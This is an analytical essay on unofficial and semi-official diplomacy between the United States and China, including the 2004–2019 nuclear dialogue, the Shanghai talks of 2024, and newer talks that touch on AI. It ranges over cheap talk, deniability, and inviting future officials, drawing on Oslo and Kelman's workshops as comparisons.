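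A Chinese scholar may prefer to leave unclear whether they speak for the government. Other participants listen more closely to a scholar who might be speaking for Beijing than to one who is guessing at its views. If the scholar does have instructions from a ministry, sounding like a private person protects that ministry.

Chinese listeners also have to work out whether American participants speak for their government. During the US–China nuclear dialogue of 2004 to 2019, serving American officials began their remarks by saying that they spoke in a private capacity. But *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020), a review by two long-time participants, reports that the American side consulted the State and Defense departments beforehand about which messages to send.

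Americans know less about the arrangements in Beijing. *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (Wheeler 2014), a study for a research centre that works for the Pentagon, found that Americans knew of routine steps, such as the Communist Party approving Chinese participants' prepared remarks, but could not tell how much further the Party's control went.

### Deniability and cheap talk

David Edelman told the Brookings podcast that Track II gives governments "total deniability" about the results. This lets the government sending a message drop an idea that is poorly received, and lets the receiving government's people hear an awkward proposal without appearing to negotiate. Randa Slim, who runs dialogues on the Middle East, similarly says in Carnegie Corporation's *Q&A* (2016) that participants can float trial balloons "without any binding commitments".

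Britain relied on deniability in its contacts with the Irish Republican Army (IRA). In November 1993 Prime Minister John Major told Parliament that talking to the IRA would turn his stomach and that "we will not do it". His government had already begun secret discussions through intermediaries, according to Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015).

A government risks little by sending a message it can disown, and the listener knows this. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that carry no penalty for the speaker, bind nobody and cannot be verified at the time.

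Cheap talk can still be informative. If two drivers meet on a narrow road and one shouts "I'll go left", the other can believe it, because neither wants a crash. If someone selling a car says it runs perfectly, the buyer learns almost nothing, because a seller with a bad car would say the same. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a speaker can credibly convey more detail when the speaker's interests are closer to the listener's. When their interests differ somewhat, the listener may be able to believe a rough statement, such as "this would be hard for us", but not a precise one. Speakers also have a reason to be honest if they expect to meet the same people again, or if the listener can later check what they said.

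Santoro and Gromoll write that the Americans gave little weight to China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, because nobody could verify it and it did not necessarily shape China's forces or strategy.

An example with invented numbers shows why hearing the pledge again makes so little difference. Suppose an American thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the pledge has secret exceptions, and a Chinese participant then repeats that China will never strike first. A government with secret exceptions would rarely admit them, so the chance of hearing this is 90 per cent if there are exceptions and 95 per cent if there are none. The American's estimate should fall only from 30 to 29 per cent.

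Suppose the participant instead concedes that the pledge might not survive a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces. If the chance of hearing this is 30 per cent when there are exceptions and 5 per cent when there are none, the estimate should rise to 72 per cent.

Some Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogue did concede this, but they may have meant it as a warning. Wheeler heard the Chinese side argue, among other things, that some ambiguity helps a weaker country deter a stronger one. If a government with no exceptions would still hint that it had them 20 per cent of the time to frighten the Americans, the estimate rises only to 39 per cent.

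### Believing too much and believing too little

George Shultz, US secretary of state from 1982 to 1989, was "somewhat leery" of Track II because foreign governments might mistake private Americans for envoys and be confused about where the United States stood. In his recollection, quoted in Global Brief, he more than once had his officials tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with an initiative and did not endorse it. He came to see more use in Track II after he left office. His recollection does not show how often anyone was actually misled.

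American officials seem to have mistaken an unauthorised proposal for a Soviet offer during the Cuban missile crisis. On 26 October 1962 Aleksandr Feklisov, the Soviet intelligence chief in Washington, had lunch with John Scali, a television reporter. Scali then told the State Department that the Soviet Union might remove its missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. President Kennedy's advisers treated this as an offer from Moscow. Historians who later worked in Soviet archives found no sign that Moscow had authorised it, and Feklisov maintained that the idea was Scali's. The mistake did little harm, because a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, pointed towards a similar deal that evening.

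Listeners can also mistake a participant's hopes for a forecast. After Presidents Obama and Xi met in California in 2013, many Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogue said they would advise Beijing to accept official nuclear talks. The organisers were ready to draft an agenda, but Beijing kept refusing the talks. According to Santoro and Gromoll, one Chinese participant explained that Beijing "was not listening to us".

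The opposite mistake is to ignore a message that a government did send. In October 1970 Mao Zedong had the American journalist Edgar Snow stand beside him at China's National Day parade to signal interest in better relations with the United States. Snow had written sympathetically about the Chinese communists since the 1930s, and American officials did not look to him for messages from Mao. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, admitted in his memoirs that he and his colleagues had missed the signal. The mistake did little harm, because Beijing was soon sending messages through Pakistan as well.

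Clear cases of this second mistake, ignoring a real message from a government, are hard to find. A government that sends a deniable message and gets no answer has little reason to announce it, and the people who ignored the message may never learn that it came from a government. So Shultz's worry may be better known than the opposite one simply because the mistake he worried about leaves more evidence.

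How much harm a misjudgment does depends on the message. An American who mistakes the professor's remark about AI accidents for an offer will be embarrassed when Chinese officials say they have never heard of it, but ignoring a real offer may lose an agreement. When the message is an assurance about nuclear weapons, trusting it too much is more dangerous than trusting it too little.

### The Shanghai talks of March 2024

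American and Chinese experts held two days of detailed nuclear talks in Shanghai in March 2024, the first in five years. *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024), a Reuters report carried by Dawn that June, describes a US delegation of about half a dozen, including former officials and scholars, and a Chinese delegation of scholars and analysts, several of them former army officers. Reuters calls the talks both "semi-official" and "Track Two", but mentions no serving official on either side.

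The Americans feared that China might use nuclear weapons, or threaten to, if it faced defeat in a war over Taiwan. David Santoro, the American organiser of the talks, said the Chinese delegates told them they were "absolutely convinced" China could win a conventional war there without nuclear weapons. Two American delegates told Reuters that the Chinese had ruled out nuclear threats over the island. The Chinese side also said that China still had its no-first-use policy and did not want as many nuclear weapons as the United States has. Lyle Morris, another American delegate, backed up Santoro's account. Neither the Chinese delegates nor China's defence ministry responded to Reuters.

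A State Department spokesperson said that the department had known about the meeting but had not taken part. The spokesperson called such talks potentially "beneficial" but said they could not replace formal negotiations, which need people who can speak with authority about subjects that the Chinese government compartmentalizes. Reuters, however, describes Track II participants as people who can generally speak with authority on their government's position. Both descriptions can be true, because a retired Chinese officer may know exactly what Beijing says about no first use without having seen the current war plans for Taiwan.

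The assurance about Taiwan is therefore weak evidence of China's intentions. The Americans wanted to know what China would do if it began to lose a conventional war, and confidence in winning one does not answer that. The Pentagon had said in October 2023 that China would consider using nuclear weapons if a conventional defeat in Taiwan threatened Communist Party rule. The Chinese delegates would probably have given the same assurance whether or not the Pentagon was right.

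The remark about parity will be easier to test over time. The Pentagon put China's arsenal at 500 operational warheads in 2023, compared with about 1,770 deployed by the United States. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) estimates that China has 600 and projects 1,000 by 2030. That growth is consistent with what the Chinese delegates said, but it would also be consistent with a slow move towards parity.

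Morris reported a more useful remark by a Chinese delegate, who cited studies finding that an American strike could still destroy too much of China's nuclear force for it to retaliate adequately. The delegate was admitting a weakness, although the finding is also an argument for building more weapons. American analysts can examine the reasoning in such studies whether or not the delegate was instructed to mention them.

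Americans had learned from this kind of argument before. Wheeler reports that Chinese presentations at earlier talks explained why China feared that advanced SM-3 interceptors, which American ships carry to shoot down missiles, could weaken its deterrent if stationed near the US mainland. Most Americans had not appreciated this concern because the United States did not expect to keep those ships there routinely.

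### What listeners go by

The other side can start with a participant's post, but someone outside government may carry an official message, and an official may give only a personal view. Kissinger was a professor when he passed on an authorised offer for Hanoi in 1967. In July 2005 Zhu Chenghu, a serving Chinese general, told foreign reporters that China might answer American intervention over Taiwan with nuclear weapons, but he called this his personal view. *U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue* (Twomey, Lavoy and Stone, 2005) reports that Chinese participants repeatedly rejected the statement at a US–China meeting in Honolulu a few weeks later. The Americans had good reason to conclude that Zhu had not announced a new policy, though the threat had still reached Washington without Beijing having to make it.

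A participant's employer is another clue. Liu (2024) published his impressions of the Track II nuclear dialogue under his own name in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*. He works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which reportedly has ties to the Ministry of State Security. An American could not tell from this who decides what Liu says, but might guess who reads his reports.

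When several participants make the same point in the same way, they have probably agreed on it beforehand, which suggests that the message is official. At a Track II meeting in autumn 2019, for example, Chinese academics and analysts made what Santoro and Gromoll call "concerted and coordinated comments" about how American military activity might push China to expand its forces. Such repetition is weaker evidence that a message is true, because several people repeating an agreed line support it no more than one person would.

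A participant who departs from the official position is more likely to be giving a private view. In the late 2000s, Chinese delegates to the nuclear dialogue began to disagree with one another regularly. Outside the main sessions, some also told Americans which subjects were under review or in dispute in Beijing. Building that much confidence took three to five years of meetings. Wheeler still thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to know how closely the arguments in the room matched those inside the government.

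Jack Shanahan told NPR in September 2026 that Chinese participants in the AI talks were, for the first time, conceding that China lagged in some areas while insisting that AI was too important not to discuss. Such an admission is more believable than a boast, but it also strengthens China's case for relaxing controls on chips.

If Beijing officially proposed a duty to warn two months after the professor mentioned it, the Americans could be fairly confident that the professor had inside knowledge. An official statement is weaker evidence when it repeats an old policy. The assurances given in Shanghai about no first use matched Chinese statements going back to 1964, so any well-read scholar could have given them.

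Listeners need records of what each participant said and what that person's government did afterwards. Over several years, they could learn from those records whose hints were worth reporting. Americans involved in the security talks told Wheeler that poor follow-up between rounds was a major weakness, and no American organisation kept track of all the nuclear dialogues.

### Stating who speaks for whom

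The organisers of the nuclear dialogue reminded everyone at the start of each round that participants spoke in a private capacity. Participants in the 2005 Honolulu meeting were to speak as observers of their governments' policies rather than as representatives. In *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020), Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, adds that participants did not represent their employers either. These statements protect participants but are little help to listeners trying to tell who speaks for a government, because they apply equally to a professor with government instructions and one without.

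It would be more helpful for each participant to explain who employs them, which ministries they advise, whom they will brief afterwards and whether anyone has asked them to raise a particular point. They could also distinguish a personal opinion from an idea that officials are discussing. These statements can be false too, but someone who misleads the others risks losing the trust of people they will meet again in six months.

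If participants have to say whether they are acting on government instructions, a ministry may not send a message through them. Organisers could let participants decline to answer, although declining would itself make people suspicious.

If prosecutors strictly enforced the Logan Act, a Chinese official could assume that an American who came to Beijing to bargain over chip controls had the US government's permission. The act bans unauthorised dealings with foreign governments over disputes with the United States, and carries a maximum sentence of three years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conducting Foreign Relations Without Authority* (2015). Congress passed it in 1799, after George Logan, a member of the opposition party, went to France to try to reduce tensions.

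A foreign listener can infer almost nothing about an American's authority from the person's willingness to talk. The Logan Act bars US citizens from negotiating without authorization with foreign governments in disputes with the United States, but prosecution is very unlikely. The Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act* (2018) found only two prosecutions, in 1803 and 1853, the first of a Kentucky farmer who had written a newspaper article. In 1964 a federal court called some of the law's terms "vague and indefinite", and a prosecution today would probably also face a free-speech challenge. The State Department has occasionally used passport suspensions and travel restrictions to enforce the act.

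### Checking with the government

A listener can also ask the other government whether an idea has support, but only while officials are talking. Liang (2024) reported in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* that China suspended official arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan four months after the Shanghai meeting. The presidents' September 2026 summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*, but the new official dialogue lets negotiators ask whether an idea has support.

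If a Chinese professor suggests a duty to warn about AI accidents, naming the professor when checking with Beijing could damage the professor's career. A denial would not settle the matter either, since governments sometimes deny contacts they have authorised, as John Major's did with the IRA. It would be safer for an American negotiator to ask whether China would consider such a duty, without mentioning that anyone had already suggested it. Chinese officials could then take up the idea without having to explain where it came from.

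## How does a Track II dialogue become Track 1.5, and what follows?

An official at the meeting could answer some of a listener's questions immediately. The presence of a single serving official also turns a Track II meeting into a Track 1.5 one, so a dialogue can change category because one person accepted an invitation.

### How officials come in

Government funding is one way a Track II dialogue becomes Track 1.5. A ministry that pays for a dialogue will probably want reports on it, then a say in the agenda, and then a seat for one of its own people. The US–China nuclear dialogue got almost all its money from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), a Pentagon body that works against weapons of mass destruction. Santoro and Gromoll report that many American officials became regular participants over the years. But a meeting that a ministry pays for and does not attend is still Track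 II.

Officials may also come as observers. Someone who only listens does not need an agreed position, so superiors can approve the trip more easily.

Some participants take office between rounds. Brad Roberts, who attended most meetings of the nuclear dialogue, worked at research institutes before serving from 2009 to 2013 as the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear and missile defence policy. When someone in that position keeps attending, the group gains a serving official whom everyone knows as a scholar. The Chinese participants then have to work out whether their colleague has started delivering messages from the US government.

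Finally, one side may send officials while the other sends none, as seems to have happened at a meeting in Beijing in August 2026.

Some organisers choose between Track 1.5 and Track II in advance. USIP designed its US–China project on avoiding crises as Track 1.5, and Pentagon and State Department officials took part alongside a former chief of naval operations. A senior dialogue that met in New York in February 2026 kept the Track II label and relied on former officials. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Da Wei Attends the Third Meeting of the China-U.S. Senior-level Track Two* (2026), the Chinese delegation included a former deputy governor of the central bank and a former deputy head of the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The delegation's leader, Wu Ken, is harder to classify because he is president of an institute with close ties to the foreign ministry.

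### The US–China nuclear dialogue, 2004 to 2019

Experts asked for this dialogue before any government offered to pay for it. In 2002 Bates Gill, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, held an informal roundtable in Beijing on nuclear weapons in US–China relations. Roberts recalls that Gill and other participants then lobbied Washington for a regular dialogue. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted the two militaries to "demystify" themselves to each other, and the Pentagon agreed to fund the talks. Its Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on 22 meetings over 15 years, or roughly $230,000 a meeting.

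The meetings ran in two series, one in Beijing and one in Hawaii. The Beijing meetings gave Americans access to influential people, and the Chinese host also took them to see senior generals and diplomats outside the sessions. The Hawaii meetings were less formal, with a larger share of scholars and more time to discuss concepts and hypothetical crises. One of the main Chinese partners was a think tank affiliated with the armed forces, and another was affiliated with the foreign ministry.

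The first Beijing meeting, in April 2004, had 29 participants, but attendance later passed 80. By then the Chinese side included diplomats, commerce officials, weapons scientists and officers from the general staff, and the American side included retired four-star commanders and senior officials from the Defense, State and Energy departments.

Participants disagree about when the dialogue became Track 1.5. Santoro and Gromoll apply the label from 2004. Yao Yunzhu, in her chapter of Roberts's collection, says the Beijing series gained that status only in 2009, when it grew in size and seniority. They may be using different tests. Yao was a serving officer at a military research academy until 2016, and Chinese organisers may have thought of officers like her as scholars. Under the strict definition, Santoro and Gromoll are right if even one serving officer or official took part in April 2004.

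Officers of China's missile force, which would have to fire most of the weapons under discussion, were the last to join. They missed the first few rounds, then began attending in the late 2000s as observers seated against the back wall. Later they moved to the table, and some presented papers that gave the Americans some insight into how the force operated. Retired officers came before serving ones. This was presumably less risky for the force, because retired officers could report how the Americans treated their guests before it sent anyone whose words might count as official.

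### Why did Chinese participants become more open?

The Chinese delegates brought set talking points to the early meetings. Roberts says both sides often recited positions that everyone already knew. The two sides also lacked a common vocabulary. To the Chinese, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so American talk of strengthening it alarmed them. Santoro and Gromoll estimate that agreeing on such basic terms took four to five years, about as long as building confidence.

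In 2008 Chinese participants began to argue in front of the Americans about whether China should keep its no-first-use pledge. The Americans learned that a high-level review had considered dropping the pledge or adding conditions to it. Chinese participants said that Party leaders had chosen to improve the quality of the nuclear force instead of greatly enlarging it. They also disagreed among themselves about whether China needed to threaten retaliation with thousands of warheads or only the possibility that one would get through.

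Higher rank does not explain this change well, because the argument about the pledge came a year before the 2009 upgrade. Senior participants did bring knowledge that others lacked. Hu Side, a leading Chinese weapons scientist, gave a briefing on the modernisation of China's arsenal that Yao remembers as one of the two best presentations of those years. A university professor would probably not have known enough to give it, even in a relaxed meeting.

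Yao attributes the good years after 2009 to politics, especially President Obama's interest in nuclear disarmament. But relations were mixed when the Chinese delegates began to disagree openly. Late in 2008, China suspended military exchanges over American arms sales to Taiwan. Santoro and Gromoll found that, until 2018, rounds usually went ahead despite such quarrels. Senior people probably would not have come without tolerable relations, but that does not explain why the same people spoke more freely at their sixth meeting than at their first.

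Repeated contact is the explanation that best fits the dates. Many participants attended regularly, and small groups and exercises made it easier for them to talk. In the dialogue's last years, newcomers needed so much explanation that the group kept returning to old subjects, as one would expect if openness depended on participants knowing each other.

The record does not rule out two other explanations for the Chinese experts' apparent increase in candour. They knew much more about nuclear strategy by 2008 than in 2004, so they could argue in more depth, and there was a real dispute in Beijing for them to report. The judgement that they became more candid also comes mostly from Americans who took part in the dialogue or ran it.

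Which date is right still matters to anyone who organises talks. If Yao's is right, the large official contingent joined a group whose members had already learned to talk to each other. If Santoro and Gromoll's is right, officials were there from the start and openness developed anyway. Neither date supports the fear that officials always silence a meeting, but only Santoro and Gromoll's would support inviting them to the first one.

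### A bridge or a substitute?

The US government wanted the dialogue to lead to official nuclear talks. Presidents Clinton and Jiang had agreed to such talks in 1997, as had Presidents Bush and Hu in 2006, but the second agreement produced only a seminar at the Pentagon in April 2008. The dispute over Taiwan prevented a follow-up. The Obama administration then invited China to a regular dialogue on strategic stability, meaning a situation in which neither side has a reason to strike first or to start an arms race. By 2013 it had waited two years for an answer.

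After many American requests for official talks, Chinese participants began to say that such talks were unnecessary because the Track 1.5 dialogue was regular and successful. The substitution problem is that the more senior officials a mixed dialogue attracts, the more easily a government can claim that it already has all the talks it needs.

The Americans offered China a detailed briefing on the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of US nuclear policy, but only in official government-to-government talks. China declined. Santoro and Gromoll assume that it expected to get the information elsewhere, and the Americans did discuss these reviews at length in the mixed dialogue. Washington also warned that it might stop paying for the dialogue.

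An invented example shows when such a warning could work. Suppose China values what it would learn from official talks at 10 but puts their drawbacks at 6, because the Americans would press it to reveal how many warheads it has, which leaves a net value of 4. For mixed talks, it puts the benefits at 7 and the drawbacks at 1, which leaves 6. If China sees no need for both, it will choose the mixed talks. Once Washington ends them, China accepts official talks, because a net value of 4 is better than nothing.

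Now suppose the cost of official talks is 12. Their net value is minus 2, so China refuses them whether or not the mixed dialogue exists. If the dialogue ends, both sides lose a useful meeting and gain nothing.

The second case looks closer to what happened. China was reluctant before the dialogue existed, and its other reasons for refusing were that it expected pressure to disclose its forces, did not want to imitate the hostile US–Soviet relationship, and had a much smaller arsenal. After the Americans ended the dialogue, the two governments held no official arms control talks until November 2023, and China suspended those the following July. These events are a poor test of the American threat, though, because relations were by then so bad that China might have refused even if the numbers in the first case had once been right.

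The Chinese participants also did not all agree that Track 1.5 was enough. Roberts writes that the Party rejected its experts' apparently unanimous advice to accept the American invitation. Some participants may therefore have been defending a decision they had argued against at home.

### How the nuclear dialogue ended

The last Beijing round took place in 2017 and the last Hawaii round in mid-2019. Some accounts date the end of the dialogue to 2019, when DTRA withdrew its support, and others to March 2020, when the deadline for China to reschedule a Beijing round expired and the Americans formally closed it. The two sides explain these events differently.

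| What happened | American explanation | Chinese explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No Beijing round in 2018 or 2019 | China failed to host and did not respond to repeated requests | New US sanctions on the Chinese military's equipment department and its head forced the 2018 postponement |
| Fewer senior Chinese participants | The dialogue was losing value, and Chinese commitment seemed to be falling | Visas were harder to get, and some participants suffered harassment at US airports or faced new security restrictions |
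| No official nuclear talks | The dialogue had failed to achieve a main aim, so the US had to act on its warnings | An unrealistic American aim got in the way of talks that were useful in themselves |
| Worsening relations | China had become more powerful and assertive | The Trump administration had taken a combative approach |

Li Shangfu, who headed the equipment department, later became defence minister and met Kissinger in 2023. Washington announced the sanctions on 20 September 2018. According to Santoro and Gromoll, China said late that summer that it was not ready to host, so the sanctions could have caused the postponement or given China a reason for a decision it had already made.

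The explanations for falling seniority are compatible. A general who expects trouble at Honolulu airport may stay home, and the Americans may then take the absence as a sign that Beijing has lost interest. No missile-force officers came to the last round, and Santoro and Gromoll could not tell whether this was a protest or an immigration problem. They report that the Chinese side sent word that the military would return if the talks resumed.

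DTRA also had reasons unrelated to Beijing's conduct. According to Roberts, each meeting seemed to yield fewer new insights, and the agency wanted to spend its limited money on talks with allies and partners.

Academics from both countries met in Beijing in the autumn of 2019 without the official framework, so the dialogue had in effect returned to Track II.

### Oslo, 1993

The talks that led to the Oslo Accords changed track within months. They began in Norway in January 1993 between two Israeli academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, and officials of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) led by Ahmed Qurei. Israel's deputy foreign minister, Yossi Beilin, backed the academics but could disown them. USIP describes the talks as starting on Track 2 and ending on Track 1, which is accurate for the Israelis, but the Palestinian participants worked for their leadership from the first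 day.

The group drafted a declaration of principles, and the PLO wanted proof that the Israeli government supported it. In May, Uri Savir, the director general of Israel's foreign ministry, took over the Israeli delegation. Hirschfeld and Pundak stayed on in a supporting role. The negotiators initialled an agreement in August, and the two sides signed it in Washington on 13 September.

Savir came with instructions from his government, and his arrival turned the Norwegian talks into a negotiation. The American and Chinese officials who joined the nuclear dialogue never had instructions, at least formally, and were still speaking in a private capacity after 15 years. Their arrival made the dialogue better informed but didn't turn it into a negotiation.

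Oslo also replaced official talks, since the public Israeli-Palestinian negotiations, which formally excluded the PLO, were making little progress. This did not harm the search for an agreement, because the people who took over in Norway could commit their leaders. The substitution also depended on both leaderships wanting a deal. Beijing did not want a nuclear negotiation, and sending a vice minister to Hawaii would not have changed that.

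### The Beijing meeting of August 2026

AI now appears on the agenda of a general Track 1.5 dialogue between China and the United States. The Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, started the dialogue with a video meeting in October 2023. A second meeting followed in June 2024 and a third in Beijing on 25 August 2026.

About 40 people attended the third China-U.S. Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing. The Chinese side included officials from government departments and local governments as well as scholars, and Liu Haixing, the head of the International Department, gave the keynote, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026).

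On the American side, China Daily's *Dialogue seeks tangible results in Sino-US ties* (2026) names John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's trustees; Christopher Nixon Cox, a grandson of President Nixon; and Sean Stein and Craig Allen, the current and former presidents of the US-China Business Council. Stein and Allen are also retired officials, having served as consul general in Shanghai and ambassador to Brunei respectively. Feng (2026), in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, writes that government officials from both countries took part, but identifies no serving American official. Unless one attended without being named, the meeting was Track 1.5 only for the Chinese and was still Track II for the Americans.

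The Americans had access to senior officials in Beijing. Wang Huning, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body, received them the day before, according to Xinhua's *Wang Huning meets US delegates attending third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue* (2026). Thornton's delegation also met Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with Co-Chair of Board of Trustees* (2026). The Chinese officials had no equivalent access to the US government and had to rely on a business leader or a retired ambassador to take their messages back to Washington.

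There is little sign that officials used the occasion to speak as individuals. Chinese media published the main points of Liu's speech. Feng reports that participants held "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges, but outsiders cannot judge candour from this stock phrase. The same words describe the 2024 meeting, and Global Times reported that China's commerce ministry used them for its trade consultations with the United States in September 2026.

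Participants discussed AI on the same day as trade, health, agriculture and many other subjects. Cox's example of common ground was the need to stop AI from harming children, which neither government would dispute. A dialogue this broad can signal that leaders approve of talking about AI, but it is poorly suited to deciding which accidents one country must report to the other.

The Asia Society dialogue's slow pace is another obstacle. It has met about once every 17 months, while the nuclear dialogue averaged about one and a half meetings a year. Participants in the nuclear dialogue needed three to five years to build confidence, or roughly four to seven meetings. At its current rate, the Asia Society dialogue would hold its fourth meeting in early 2028 and its seventh in 2032. This comparison assumes that the same people keep coming. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI has met far more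 often.

### Mixed talks beside an official channel

During the second Asia Society meeting, in June 2024, Zhang Tengjun of the China Institute of International Studies told China Daily that Track 1.5 was especially important because communication between the American and Chinese governments was "not very smooth". By that reasoning, Track 1.5 talks on AI became less important when the governments resumed their own talks in September 2026, because American officials can now put questions to the Chinese commerce ministry directly.

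The nuclear dialogue gives a more specific reason to expect a smaller role. Its participants took up nuclear security (protecting nuclear material from theft) but soon stopped discussing it regularly. Roberts says the subject was too sensitive for the mixed group because officials were already working on it intensively. The same could happen to AI testing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports plans for an official dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Officials preparing those talks may not want colleagues to explore rival proposals in a private capacity.

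But an official channel also gives mixed talks somewhere to send their results. Jennifer Staats of USIP says both Track 1.5 and Track II work best when they have some connection to formal policy. Lewis Dunn, a former US arms control official who attended many of the nuclear rounds, proposes in Roberts's collection that a mixed group do the first analysis of subjects not ready for official talks. Officials would then confirm any assurances and negotiate specific steps.

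A mixed group could compare possible thresholds for an AI incident alert while the governments decide who would receive it. It could also discuss how chip controls affect cooperation on safety, since officials left those controls out of their September talks.

Unofficial AI talks could still replace official ones on particular subjects. Now that both governments have agreed to official talks, neither can easily say that unofficial ones make them unnecessary, but either could send an awkward subject to the mixed group and leave it there. One safeguard is for officials to set a date by which they will either take the subject back or say publicly that they have dropped it.

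Mixed talks would matter more again if the official channel lapsed, as it did after Geneva in 2024. Organisers could not build a trusted group at short notice, which is a reason to keep an existing group meeting even when it seems to add little.

### Letting officials in or keeping them out

The main argument for letting officials gradually join is that they hear the other side directly. The nuclear dialogue gave Americans rare contact with the Chinese military, and Roberts says it helped newly appointed officials learn the subject quickly. Yao believes the trust it built improved the advice both governments received.

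Better advice did not change policy much. Roberts credits the dialogue with informing American policy and testing a few ideas, but concludes that the United States did not adapt its policies to what it had learned about China. Beijing ignored its experts' advice on official talks. Neither government gave the other the assurance it most wanted. China wanted American acceptance that it could always retaliate, and the United States wanted openness about the size of China's future arsenal. Officials took part in the dialogue for years, so a lack of access to them was evidently not the obstacle.

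Opponents of the shift to Track 1.5 can point out that when officials take part, attendance becomes a political signal. If China's missile force misses a meeting, the other participants wonder what Beijing means by it, whereas they would assume an absent professor was busy. Sanctions, visa disputes and suspensions of military contact also disrupt a dialogue more easily when it depends on serving officers. Yao mentions a dialogue between scientists from the two countries that began in 1988 and was still running in 2020, after the mixed dialogue had closed. This is only one case, but independence from a defence agency's budget may have helped it last.

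Staats adds that discussion can be more open, and a deadlock easier to break, when officials are absent. Participants in the nuclear dialogues did disagree openly with officials present, but we can't tell from the record what the Chinese participants would have said without them. Having officials in the room may also narrow what a group thinks is worth proposing, as in Kraft's autonomy dilemma. The drift to Track 1.5 is awkward to reverse, because withdrawing a ministry's invitation can look like an insult.

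How much these arguments matter depends on how long the group has been meeting. Including officials could do the most harm to a new AI group whose members barely know each other, because nobody yet has a reason to risk an unscripted remark. A group that has met for years can include them more safely and has more to show them. It should still check that both governments intend to send someone, or at least that the side without officials has arranged to brief its own government.

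Organisers can vary the membership from meeting to meeting. Roberts thinks the nuclear dialogue worked best when formal rounds in Beijing alternated with informal ones in Hawaii, where scholars made up more of the group. An AI dialogue could go further and hold one round a year for experts alone, followed by another with officials. The experts would then have to agree on what to tell the officials about the first round.

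## Can organisers invite people who will hold power later?

Organisers who cannot get an official into a meeting, or would rather not have one there, can invite a "future influential", someone who holds no government post at the time of the talks but has a fair chance of getting one later. If the plan works, the guest speaks freely now and has access to government in five or ten years. *A Social-Psychological Approach To Conflict Resolution* (Demirdöğen, 2011) uses a similar term, "pre-influentials", for advanced graduate students who hoped for political careers. The idea also covers people further into their careers, such as a 45-year-old professor whose party is out of power.

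Some donors fund talks partly because participants may hold power later. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, has supported several US–China dialogues, including the Brookings–Tsinghua one. Its *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* argues that Western governments have too few people who understand AI, and even fewer who also understand relations with China. People who have spent years in these talks should therefore be in demand.

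### Kelman's workshops

The best-known attempt to work this way is that of Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard who began holding workshops for Israelis and Palestinians in 1971. He took the format from John Burton, a former Australian diplomat who had run a workshop on Cyprus in London in 1966. Kelman chose the participants himself, whereas in Burton's design, as Rouhana explains, decision-makers on each side would designate them and hear the results.

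He describes his reasoning in two articles in *Pioneers in Peace Psychology* (Wessells, McKay and Roe, 2010). To balance access against candour, he invited people who had political influence but no executive post: members of parliament, party figures, former ministers and generals, journalists, and academics who also wrote for newspapers. He wanted people from the political mainstream who were open to a negotiated settlement. Some of the academics had already served as advisers or diplomats and were, he writes, "likely to do so again in the future".

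Most of these guests already had influence. The students at the first workshop did not, so they are a clearer test of the idea. Kelman told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that one of the Palestinians later ran Jordan's national archives (Tibon, 2017). One of the Israelis, Daniel Ben-Simon, became a member of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, in 2009, 38 years after the workshop.

Kelman had faster results with a group he and Rouhana started in 1990. Its members agreed to meet three times in one year but continued until 1993. Official Arab–Israeli talks opened in Madrid in the autumn of 1991, and four of the group's six Palestinians joined the Palestinian negotiating team. In 1992 the Labor Party won Israel's election, and several of the Israeli members took senior posts in the new government. Some of the new officials then left the group, and those who stayed spent much of their next two summer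 meetings discussing whether negotiators belonged in it.

The rules at Madrid help to explain why the proportion was so high, at four out of six. They excluded the PLO, so the Palestinian delegates had to come from outside the PLO's official ranks, and most were residents of the occupied territories. Kelman had been looking for the same kind of person, someone with political standing but no official position, and there were few of them. Other people negotiated the Oslo Accords in Norway, so the appointments did not give his guests a part in the breakthrough.

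Kelman writes that many participants from earlier workshops also took part in the discussions that led to Oslo. He claims his work, along with many other efforts, played a "modest but not insignificant role" in preparing the ground, but concedes he has no systematic evidence for this. In 2017, he estimated that about 400 Israelis and Palestinians had attended his workshops. He told Tibon that he could not point to any dramatic effect on the conflict, and that the workshops mattered most for keeping alive a sense that peace was possible.

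### Cairo, Moscow, Prague and Tehran

Boutros Boutros-Ghali rose faster than any of Kelman's other contacts. In 1976, as a professor at Cairo University, he helped Kelman organise a three-day discussion of how Arabs and Israelis saw each other. By the end of 1977 he was Egypt's acting foreign minister, just as President Anwar Sadat was making peace with Israel. Kelman concluded that the discussion had been part of a rethinking of Israel among Egyptian leaders. If so, the meeting may have been as much a result of that rethinking as a contribution to it.

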